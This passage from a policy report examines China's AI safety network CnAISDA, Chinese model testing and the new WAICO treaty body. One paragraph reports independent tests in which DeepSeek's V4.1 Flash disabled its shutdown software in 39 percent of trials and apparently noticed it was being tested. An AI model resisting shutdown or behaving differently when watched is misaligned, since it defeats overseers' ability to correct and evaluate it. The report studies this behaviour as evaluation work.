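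CAISI's critics sometimes underrate the outside checks on its work. Anyone with enough computing power can download V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 and repeat the public tests. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks, the best result Irregular had found for an openly available model, but still trailed the leading American models.

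Britain and Japan are American allies, so their agreement may not persuade a government that distrusts all three. The hijacking and censorship results need outside confirmation most, because they directly affect whether a ministry should buy a Chinese model. CAISI's current hijacking test is private, but a university in Brazil or Indonesia could write its own in Portuguese or Indonesian and run it on both Chinese and American models.

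## China's AI Safety and Development Association

China has no single counterpart to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese experts present abroad as their country's AI safety institute, is a network of eight universities and research institutes. It has no known mandate to test Chinese models. The fullest account of its origins is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents.

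### Eight members and one address

Tsinghua University in Beijing is the centre of the network. CnAISDA uses a Tsinghua address and telephone number, and most of its best-known experts are based there. The other founders are Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, two state-backed laboratories (the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, or BAAI, and Shanghai AI Laboratory) and two research bodies under the industry ministry.

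One of the ministry's bodies, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), was an obvious choice because it works on AI standards and tests models. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little to do with AI. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association, and has a branch that serves the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or may represent the interests of economic development among members who worry about safety.

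In October 2024, Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* recommended five Chinese institutions to foreign safety institutes seeking partners. Four of them are now in the network, one as part of Tsinghua. The fifth, the national standards committee TC260, is not a member, so the network lacks one of the institutions with the most influence over what developers must do.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced the association, although its website did not mention her. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, advises the State Council,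 China's cabinet. Yao and Xue helped write a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Another leading figure, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks and runs a separate safety institute for the city of Beijing.

### Why a network suited the government

Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support". An official of the National Development and Reform Commission later confirmed this publicly, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 follow-up by the Carnegie authors. Neither statement makes clear who supervises CnAISDA. When CnAISDA launched, DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* found no clear sign that the association was a formal government office, though some of its members sit under ministries and the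 state oversees them all. This vagueness is convenient for Beijing because Fu, Yao and Xue can speak for China at a conference without committing the government to anything.

Domestic rivalry was a more immediate reason for choosing a network. In the second half of 2024, several groups seemed to be bidding to become China's safety institute. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a national one. To create a single agency, the government would have had to choose one of the contenders and decide which powers to give it, when the internet regulator, the industry ministry and others already shared responsibility for AI. A network put all the leading contenders under one name and left the question of powers open. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so the arrangement did not look strange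 abroad.

### From scientists' warnings to the Paris launch

Some Chinese researchers were already worried about catastrophic risks from AI in the late 2010s. Their concern reached official policy in 2021, when an advisory committee chaired by Xue published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. Regulators still focused mainly on political content for the next two years.

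The scientists' contacts abroad gave them more influence at home. In May 2023 leading Chinese academics and executives signed a one-sentence statement, organised by an American nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Other joint statements with Western scientists followed. Despite considerable controversy, Britain invited China to the Bletchley Park summit that November, where the new British and American safety institutes gave Chinese experts a model to copy.

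The idea of a Chinese institute came up in public in June 2024, when several Chinese speakers at BAAI's annual conference responded warmly to remarks by the American scientist Max Tegmark. A month later, the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety, and in September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a Chinese research network for AI development and safety. No official action followed for months. When other countries' institutes met in San Francisco that November, Elmgren and Guest were still asking where China's was in *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?*

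CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. According to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, Xue has said that it serves to implement Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and to represent China in dealings with other countries' safety institutes. The launch document proposed making the United Nations the main forum for AI governance, with the safety institutes sharing methods and warnings. It also called for helping developing countries and for scientific agreement on "red lines" that AI must not cross.

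In the English version, the founders wanted governments and scientists to set "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In the Chinese version, they asked for early warnings about such systems but did not mention thresholds. The difference matters because outsiders can hold a developer to a threshold but not to a warning. The word order in the association's name also differs, with safety before development in English and after it in Chinese.

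The founders also wanted the world to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. That is hard with open-weight models, the kind that Chinese companies mostly release. In her launch article, Fu disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, about these models. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes their flaws easier to find.

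### A voice abroad or a foothold at home

Singer and colleagues offer two explanations for CnAISDA, one diplomatic and one about the people who run it.

The diplomatic explanation is that the government wanted a seat in conversations that were moving from the UN, its preferred forum, to safety institutes, which China did not have. Much about CnAISDA fits this, including its launch in Paris and its English-only website. It had no staff or budget of its own in June 2025 and still had neither that October, whereas Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and now has over 100 staff. Above all, CnAISDA had no mandate to test domestic models, although the party's 2024 decision had led many observers to expect an institute that would. This arrangement lets China discuss frontier risks without imposing new duties on Chinese developers.

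The other explanation is that the founders were worried about the risks themselves, which fits the members' records. Yao, Xue and Zeng warned of catastrophe years before the government had any use for a safety institute, in Chinese forums as well as foreign ones. They also kept the subject on CnAISDA's agenda when it was becoming less popular. France and India had announced their institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. If the founders had wanted only to be admitted, they could have copied that newer and blander approach.

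Party leaders appear to have listened to such people. In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the CnAISDA group may have influenced this, but nobody outside the leadership can confirm it. In 2026 AI safety entered a Chinese Five-Year Plan for the first time, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*.

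The two explanations could both be true, since officials may have backed the network for status while its members joined out of fear. That fear matters for safety only if it changes what Chinese laboratories do, so the better test is what has happened in China since the launch.

### At the Shanghai conferences

CnAISDA has been most visible each July at the World AI Conference. In 2025 it hosted the event's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*). Other panels covered risks from AI agents and how countries could verify each other's technical commitments.

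In 2026 the association held a closed evening workshop on testing frontier AI. More than 70 people came, including embassy science officials and members of delegations from the United States, Britain, India and Singapore. Yao named three dangers: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". Researchers from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory presented safety benchmarks and a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety work is. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, describes the association as "representing China" and lists no agreement or joint test among the workshop's results.

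The workshop took place two days after the WAICO signing. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that WAICO would replace CnAISDA as China's main representative abroad. So far it has not, at least in the meetings where evaluators compare methods.

American policy makes those meetings harder. In March 2025 the Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts American organisations from trading with it or giving it technology. Talking to BAAI is still legal, but it is unclear when a discussion of AI testing counts as technology transfer. Singapore has no such list, and has worked with BAAI on attacking models to find their weaknesses.

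### What the companies promised and what they published

In December 2024, an industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry published safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The commitments closely resemble those made at a summit in Seoul that May by developers from several countries, including the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai). At the 2025 Shanghai conference, companies renewed the Chinese commitments under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign again.

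The central promise in Seoul was to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which the developer would act. AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept it, though compliance elsewhere was also uneven. That December, a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, graded eight AI companies. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D or D-minus, and none of them had a public safety framework. No American company scored above the C range. The reviewers gave the Chinese companies credit for binding rules on labelling and incident reports. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* describes these rules as giving them a firmer baseline than Western companies on some measures.

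The research firm SemiAnalysis has since counted the safety results published by nine leading Chinese developers. Of the 857 models they released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, 31 had a published safety result that could be tied to that model, and only nine of those results came out by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. These figures may make the developers' safety testing look worse than it is, because the count gives minor releases the same weight as flagships and leaves out private tests. SemiAnalysis also gave no American figures for comparison. Regardless of how many releases are counted, it found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control.

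In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Graylin reports from conversations at several laboratories that most treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, which are mainly about content. Some of the people Graylin spoke to blamed the US government, arguing that a company short of chips will use the ones it has for training and test less thoroughly. The argument is self-serving but not absurd, since testing a large model thoroughly takes a lot of computing power.

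### Shanghai AI Laboratory and the independent testers

The most serious Chinese testing comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a CnAISDA member, and Concordia AI, which is outside the network. In July 2025 they published a framework for managing frontier risks, with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Concordia ran the biological and chemical tests, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The testers used Inspect, the British institute's free evaluation software. Chinese researchers had previously paid little attention to biological weapons or to models that deceive their overseers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked on how similar the new tests were to British and American ones.

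The framework sets red lines and yellow lines for hacking, biological threats, mass manipulation and loss of control. A red line is an outcome nobody should accept, such as a model that enables a biological attack. A yellow line is an early sign that a model is approaching a red line, at which point its developer should add safeguards. The laboratory extended its tests in February 2026, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists 17 harder scenarios for autonomous cyberattacks and describes a method in which attacking and defending AI systems find and patch flaws.

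A second version of the framework followed, and in November 2026 Concordia and Z.ai produced a companion for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) identify which of the earlier procedures assume that the developer still controls the model. Monitoring users, banning accounts and withdrawing a release all do. Since none of these works once people have downloaded the weights, Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should trigger a yellow or red line earlier than a closed one with the same abilities. They decide how much earlier by estimating the likelihood and severity of harm from where people will run the model, who might abuse it, what it can do, and how well society could absorb the damage.

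This is a real concession from a company whose business depends on open releases. Tse and colleagues are less convincing when they leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse. They see no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk, but they also stress that nobody can recall an open-weight model, which seems most dangerous when the model itself is the source of the harm.

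Zeng's institute in Beijing works on the wider question of which risks to test for. In February, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced the institute's benchmark of the same name, which extends to agents that act alone, AI in scientific research, and existential risk. Concordia also runs a public platform that tracks risk across models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that in August 2026 the platform's risk indices rose severalfold and several models crossed a key threshold.

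In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation with no official role whose core members come from Tsinghua, ran 34 tests of how DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash behaves as an agent. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of trials. This fell to 2 percent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model did better than earlier V4 models on several tests, including one about blackmail. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave worse in ordinary use. Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek, and tested the model through the public interface after DeepSeek had already decided what to release.

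### Signs of a state testing regime

During 2026 several Chinese state bodies moved towards testing AI themselves, none of them through CnAISDA. The city of Beijing opened a testing centre for data and AI security in March. In May the national computer emergency response team announced an initiative to test AI cybersecurity, with guidance from the CAC and other agencies (Digital Policy Alert, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity*, 2026). In July a research centre under the industry ministry, which is not one of the ministry's two bodies in CnAISDA, began recruiting companies to build a safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) names the risks as data leaks and false answers, which are far from Yao's concern about AI as a new species.

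The strongest signal came on 29 June, when a State Council meeting under Premier Li Qiang called for better systems of AI testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interprets this as preparation for controlling model releases. But the national AI safety framework, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, still imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities. Its preface describes the danger more strongly than earlier editions did, warning that AI already shows signs of improving itself and that its speed and direction might escape human prediction and control.

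CnAISDA's members can take part in this work. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new standards group whose vice-chairs come from CAICT, the emergency response team, a police research institute and the state's information security evaluation centre. At its first meeting, in March, Zhou urged the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise one another's test results (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). If China creates a binding test for dangerous capabilities, it will more likely come from a group like this than from a workshop held in CnAISDA's name.

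Triolo, who wrote part of the Asia Society report on the 2026 conference, thinks foreigners were wrong to keep looking for one Chinese institute. He sees specialised bodies dividing the work, with those in Shanghai building the testing infrastructure and those in Beijing deciding which risks to test for. Graylin, in the same report, found that regulators were still focused mainly on controlling information. Both can be right, because the researchers Triolo met are not the officials who approve models.

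### Compared with CAISI

| | CnAISDA and its members | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Network with government backing, not clearly a government office | Part of a Commerce Department agency |
| Staff and money | No dedicated staff or budget as of October 2025; members use their own | About $15 million a year, plus experts from other agencies |
| Power over developers | None known | None; developers take part voluntarily |
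| Access to unreleased models | No public evidence of a right to it | By agreement, often with safeguards reduced |
| Published results | Members' own tests of Chinese and foreign models | At least six assessments of Chinese models |

The largest practical difference is access to models before release. Shanghai AI Laboratory is able to test them because it trains large models itself and runs OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform. But Triolo found little public evidence that the lab can demand an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one. The lab also competes with the companies whose models it would be judging. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* describes a split between expertise and authority in Washington too.

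CnAISDA's agenda reflects the US-China rivalry less than CAISI's mandate does. Its launch text names no adversary, and its founders were acting on their concerns about AI before the state took an interest. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published an analysis of both Chinese and foreign models, whereas CAISI's reports single out Chinese ones. National interest still appears in milder ways. Fu, for example, used the launch to defend the open models that China's industry sells.

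No Chinese official is known to have used the network's test results to warn buyers against American AI, and officials can issue such warnings without its help. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI hacking model could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, as The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports. No CnAISDA member's test is publicly known to have delayed a Chinese release, either. The network's results have so far done little to hinder American or Chinese AI, so a foreign government has more reason to doubt its influence within China than its motives.

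Outsiders can check much of the work because many of the models are open-weight, the British software is free, and Fangcun needed only a customer's access to DeepSeek. They can't tell whether Chinese companies run unpublished dangerous-capability tests before release, and CnAISDA has no known power to find out.

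## The World AI Cooperation Organization

CnAISDA gives Chinese scientists a way to meet foreign evaluators, but no government is a member or has obligations to it. The members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will be governments, which will vote and pay annual dues. By China's count, 38 countries have signed its founding agreement. The agreement takes effect once three countries ratify it, and by early December 2026 only China was publicly known to have done so.

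### From Xi's initiative to the signing

In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government supported talks within the United Nations on a new international institution to govern AI. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China later built, is outside the UN, and its name refers to cooperation rather than governance. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China could create such a body with only the countries that wanted to join, whereas the United States and its allies could have delayed or weakened a UN institution.

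Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal on 26 July 2025, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presents it as part of a Chinese effort to make AI's development and governance more open and equitable. Li announced it together with the Global AI Governance Action Plan, a 13-point road map covering subjects such as safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. Arindrajit Basu's Carnegie Endowment essay *China’s Pivot on Global AI* (2026) notes that the plan calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, and that the proposal for the new organisation gave few practical details.

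For almost a year, no country said publicly that it would join. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) includes Xi's attendance at the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, that November in its account of the preparations. By June 2026 the government was stepping up preparations and inviting all countries to take part. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres watched. So many signatures in one day suggest months of private diplomacy.

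Xi told the conference the next day that WAICO would be a milestone in the history of AI, although the organisation did not yet legally exist. A government that signs the agreement shows that it intends to join and, under general treaty law, must not undermine the agreement in the meantime, but it becomes a member only by ratifying. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to do so and described the organisation as still under preparation, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

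### Who signed and who stayed away

Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela signed on the first day, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The African countries included Kenya and South Africa, and the Asian ones included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. These add up to 28, so the 29th signatory may be China itself.

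Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists them as Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. In November Guo counted 38 founding members, so one more country had presumably signed by then.

The United States did not sign, and no member of the European Union is among the signatories that Reuters, Xinhua or the Chinese foreign ministry have named. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations at the conference, but many of the governments that attended did not sign either. Some may still be deciding, and others may have come only for the technology.

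Konstantinos Magliveras, an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean in Greece, argues in a commentary on the agreement that the EU will never be interested in WAICO, if only because it already has a binding AI law. That law is a poor explanation, since WAICO does not require its members to adopt or drop any rules. A more obvious reason for European governments to be cautious is that a rival of their main ally proposed the organisation and will host it.

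### What members agree to

Under Article 2, WAICO's four purposes are to develop AI that puts people first and is available to everyone, to expand cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access between countries, and to jointly address AI's risks while promoting AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists similar aims.

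Article 3 confines the organisation to civilian AI. WAICO therefore has no role in the question that Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen, human involvement in military decisions, though it could discuss how criminals misuse a commercial model. The same article lists what the organisation will do:

- run a platform that matches supply and demand among members;
- help countries build their own AI skills and capacity;
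- align development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and share good practice;
- support scientific cooperation and a shared open-source ecosystem;
- promote global governance of AI in step with the work of the UN;
- work with other international organisations.

Only two organs are certain, a Council of all the members that makes the decisions and a Secretariat that supports it. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session, "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", and can set up subsidiary bodies. Magliveras found no details of the chairperson's powers, which he expects the Council to settle in its rules of procedure. He also describes no method for choosing the head of the Secretariat. Because the full membership meets once a year, the head of the permanent staff in Shanghai could have more influence than the chairperson.

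Article 10 opens membership to any state and sets no conditions, but the Council must approve each application. Under Article 17, a member can leave with at least a year's notice but must still pay what it owes. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported after the signing that membership would not affect a country's cooperation with others or unnecessarily limit its AI development.

Under China's description of the agreement, a country can belong to WAICO and keep buying American chips. Any pressure to choose between membership and the chips, such as the warning letter that American officials were reportedly preparing in August, would have to come from outside the agreement.

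### How many votes carry a decision

According to Magliveras, Article 7 requires a quorum of two thirds of all members for Council meetings, and the Council tries to decide by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, a decision needs two thirds of the members "present and voting". He argues that this lets 13 countries decide for 29, and that a single country could decide for an organisation of three. Both figures are slightly wrong, but the weakness he identifies is real.

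Two thirds of 29 is 19.33, so at least 20 members must attend. If all 20 vote, a decision needs 14 votes, because two thirds of 20 is 13.33. With three members, the quorum is two, and both must agree because two thirds of two is 1.33. Magliveras seems to have rounded down in both cases, but a minimum has to be rounded up.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member attends and votes | Magliveras's figure |
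|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 13 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | none given |

Abstentions can reduce the number of votes needed to pass a decision. In the UN General Assembly, "present and voting" covers only countries that vote yes or no, so a country that abstains counts towards the quorum but not towards the total from which the majority is calculated. If WAICO follows that practice and one of 20 members present abstains, 13 of the remaining 19 votes would be enough. If five abstain, ten of 15 would be enough. In the organisation of three, if only two members are present, one could pass a decision alone if the other abstained, but not if the other voted against.

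Magliveras's figures are therefore possible outcomes, but they don't follow from the quorum alone. If abstentions aren't counted, the minimum for an organisation of 29 is in theory one vote, not 13, because 19 of the 20 countries present could abstain. If abstentions count as votes cast, the minimum is 14 votes among 29 members and two among three. The Council could settle the matter in its rules of procedure. It could also copy the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, which postpones a question when more than half of the delegations abstain.

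Even with no abstentions, a minority of members can make decisions for the whole organisation. Two thirds of a two-thirds quorum is four ninths of the membership, or about 44 percent, which rounding raises to 48 percent for 29 members and 47 percent for 38. This is common in international bodies, and countries that dislike a decision can attend the next meeting. For WAICO the risk is greatest at the start, because the agreement enters into force with the third ratification, under Article 15, and nobody knows when the other signatories will follow. With six members, four would make a quorum and three votes could be enough for a decision.

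A small first Council could make some of the most important decisions. It would have to write the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, set each member's dues and decide whom else to admit. Governments that ratify later could change these rules, but they would need a two-thirds majority.

Magliveras mentions no veto or weighted voting, so China could be outvoted, even by just two members if the organisation had only three. They would be unlikely to do so, because China proposed the organisation and hosts it, but Laos formally has as many votes as China. Whether WAICO shrinks to an arrangement between two countries, a danger Magliveras describes, depends on whether the other signatories ratify the agreement. It has 38 signatories and needs only three ratifications to take effect.

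### Who pays

Under Article 9, members pay annual dues on a scale based on their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The postal union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. Each class corresponds to a number of units, and a country's share of the budget is its units divided by the total units of all members.

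Suppose that WAICO had 29 members, with China in a class of 50 units and the other 28 paying one unit each. China would pay 50 of the 78 units, or about 64 percent of the budget, and each of the others would pay about 1.3 percent. The real shares will be less lopsided, because Russia, Brazil and other large members will also pay more than one unit, and the Council may take a country's wealth into account. But a member that paid most of the budget would have more influence than the voting rule gives it, especially if the others thought it might leave.

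Magliveras couldn't see why the negotiators had picked the postal union's system. They may have chosen it for convenience, since nearly every country already has a class there and the founders could avoid a long argument about a new scale. The top class also limits what the largest economy has to pay, and the lowest keeps membership cheap for a country like Togo.

WAICO can also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn income from joint projects. The Council has to approve each contribution, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. This safeguard will be important because one of WAICO's functions is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. A company such as Alibaba could help fund the organisation while hoping to find customers through it. Magliveras's account of Article 9 includes no rule against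 this and no requirement that WAICO disclose its donors publicly.

### Beside the United Nations

China has pursued much of the same agenda at the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. It passed by consensus, so the United States did not oppose it. China also leads a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, with Zambia as co-chair. The group, whose 80 members are countries and UN bodies, holds seminars and other events.

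The UN has also set up two AI institutions of its own. The General Assembly decided to create them in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and set their terms in Resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without prescribing policy. Governments and others discuss policy responses at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in July 2026, the month of the WAICO signing.

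China's Action Plan refers approvingly to the Compact, and CCTV lists carrying out the Compact among WAICO's main tasks. Basu takes China's support for such UN processes as a sign that China wants AI diplomacy to go through a body it increasingly believes it can control. Basu may be right, but smaller countries also prefer the UN, where each has a vote.

Neither UN institution can make binding rules, which Magliveras thinks leaves an opening for WAICO. He suggests that if WAICO produced binding principles, the UN would struggle to justify leaving it out of the Dialogue, or ignoring its work if the panel ever had to draft a legal instrument. But the panel assesses science and does not draft treaties, and Magliveras cites no article that lets the Council bind members to AI rules they haven't accepted. Such a power is also unlikely given CCTV's assurance that membership brings no unnecessary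 limits.

WAICO's members could still agree on a position in Shanghai and then defend it together at the UN in New York, and Basu expects China to use the organisation this way. Thirty-eight countries are about a fifth of the UN's 193 members, too few to win a General Assembly vote by themselves, but they could shape a text that diplomats hoped to adopt by consensus. Under Article 3, WAICO is to promote convergence with the UN's work. This allows for such coordination, but it would also suit members who only wanted to avoid duplicating what the UN does.

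Guterres has treated WAICO as an addition to the UN's efforts. He attended the signing and the next day called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. On 23 November he urged countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), which suggests he did not think WAICO already provided one.

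### A seat at the table

Xi presented WAICO in July as China's answer to a call from the Global South. Guterres told the same conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI's future. *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from Kenya's public broadcaster KBC, covers all three speeches.

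The agreement supports this description. Any country can apply, the least developed can pay the lowest dues, and the chair is supposed to rotate among regions. By contrast, the network of safety institutes that the United States convened had only one African founder, Kenya. A government in Laos or Togo has had few other chances to help found an international AI body.

But membership in WAICO gives a country little influence over the companies that build frontier models. Most of these companies are American, and the United States isn't a member. China is a member, but none of the functions in Article 3 would let members question DeepSeek about a release or see the results of its safety tests. Members can influence one another's policies and the terms on which they share technology. That influence is useful, but it falls well short of what Guterres was asking for because it wouldn't change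 how the small group of companies he had in mind operates.

### A development body with few safety functions

Safety is one of WAICO's four purposes, but the organization's functions barely address it. The agreement does not provide for testing models, reporting incidents, inspecting laboratories or warning members about a dangerous release. The closest provision is the clause on aligning governance rules and technical standards, which could cover safety tests as well as data formats.

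CCTV's account of the organisation's first priorities is even more clearly about development. The first is training, joint research and technical cooperation, meant to give developing countries a share of AI's benefits. The second is matching supply with demand, using AI across the economy and building open-source software together. The third is support for the UN and for a fairer system of global governance. In November Guo named practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South as the focus, and did not mention catastrophic risk.

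Some signatories seem to have understood WAICO in the same way. Kazakhstan sent its minister for AI and digital development, Indonesia its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Togo its minister for digital transformation. Basu expects the organisation to extend China's existing network of cooperation centres, which includes one in Shanghai for the BRICS group of emerging economies and another with Laos. These centres help partners build AI infrastructure and train people to use it.

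A development body can still improve safety. Countries that cannot test a model have to trust the seller, and WAICO could train their officials to use the free testing tools that British and Chinese researchers already use. The Council could also set up a subsidiary body to agree on common tests, such as whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili or Lao, which American and Chinese developers have little commercial reason to check. No one has yet announced such a plan. Members would have more reason to want one because they would be choosing products through the organisation's supply platform.

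### State-centred norms

Basu sees WAICO as part of a larger change in Chinese diplomacy. For years China gained influence abroad mainly by exporting equipment, such as Huawei's 5G networks and facial recognition systems, and the technical standards built into it. Now, Basu argues, China also wants to change international norms so that other countries favour state control of AI and give less weight to individual liberties. Training programmes and cheap technology extend China's material power, and its work at the UN makes its approach look legitimate. China also faces less competition because the United States is withdrawing from several international bodies on digital policy.

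Parts of the agreement fit this argument. None of its four purposes mentions human rights, at least in Magliveras's summary. By contrast, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, put them in the title of its 2024 AI convention. Only states can join WAICO. Companies can give money, but civil society groups have no guaranteed role. A clause on aligning "governance rules" could also become a way to spread Chinese rules.

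The same features have less sinister explanations. Nearly all intergovernmental organisations admit only states, and alignment could mean borrowing China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, which a democracy might reasonably want to do. WAICO's decisions require consensus or two thirds of the votes, and its members include Brazil and South Africa as well as Iran and Belarus. A proposal to endorse political censorship would embarrass some members, and if 26 countries were present and voting, nine could block it.

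Basu also worries that Chinese language models might censor ideas such as the right to protest wherever people use them. CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking suggests that the model does censor, but much less in other languages than in Chinese. A member that adopted the model would not automatically import all of China's political controls.

Basu's comparison with the internet also gives his argument only mixed support. Few governments copied China's system for blocking foreign websites at first, but governments from Iran to India now shut down networks or block content. Basu concedes that they did so mainly for domestic reasons and did not simply copy China. If governments can arrive at similar controls by themselves, then a country that adopts a state-centred AI law after joining WAICO did not necessarily get the idea through its membership.

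Basu doubts that China will persuade the whole developing world. Writing in May 2026, he found that developing countries used some Chinese AI products and attended Chinese seminars but had not explicitly endorsed China's diplomatic programme or backed its proposed institutions. Many were willing to consider China's emphasis on public order and also saw value in human rights safeguards. A decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on cyber issues had not produced wholesale agreement either.

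Two months later 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement, so developing countries have now backed one of those institutions, at least on paper. His broader point still holds, because the signatories committed to much less than China's view of the state. They joined an organisation that promises training and technology, charges modest dues and lets them leave after a year. Kenya, which had earlier helped to found the American-convened network of safety institutes, did not have to leave that network to sign in Shanghai.

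## American AI exports and chip controls

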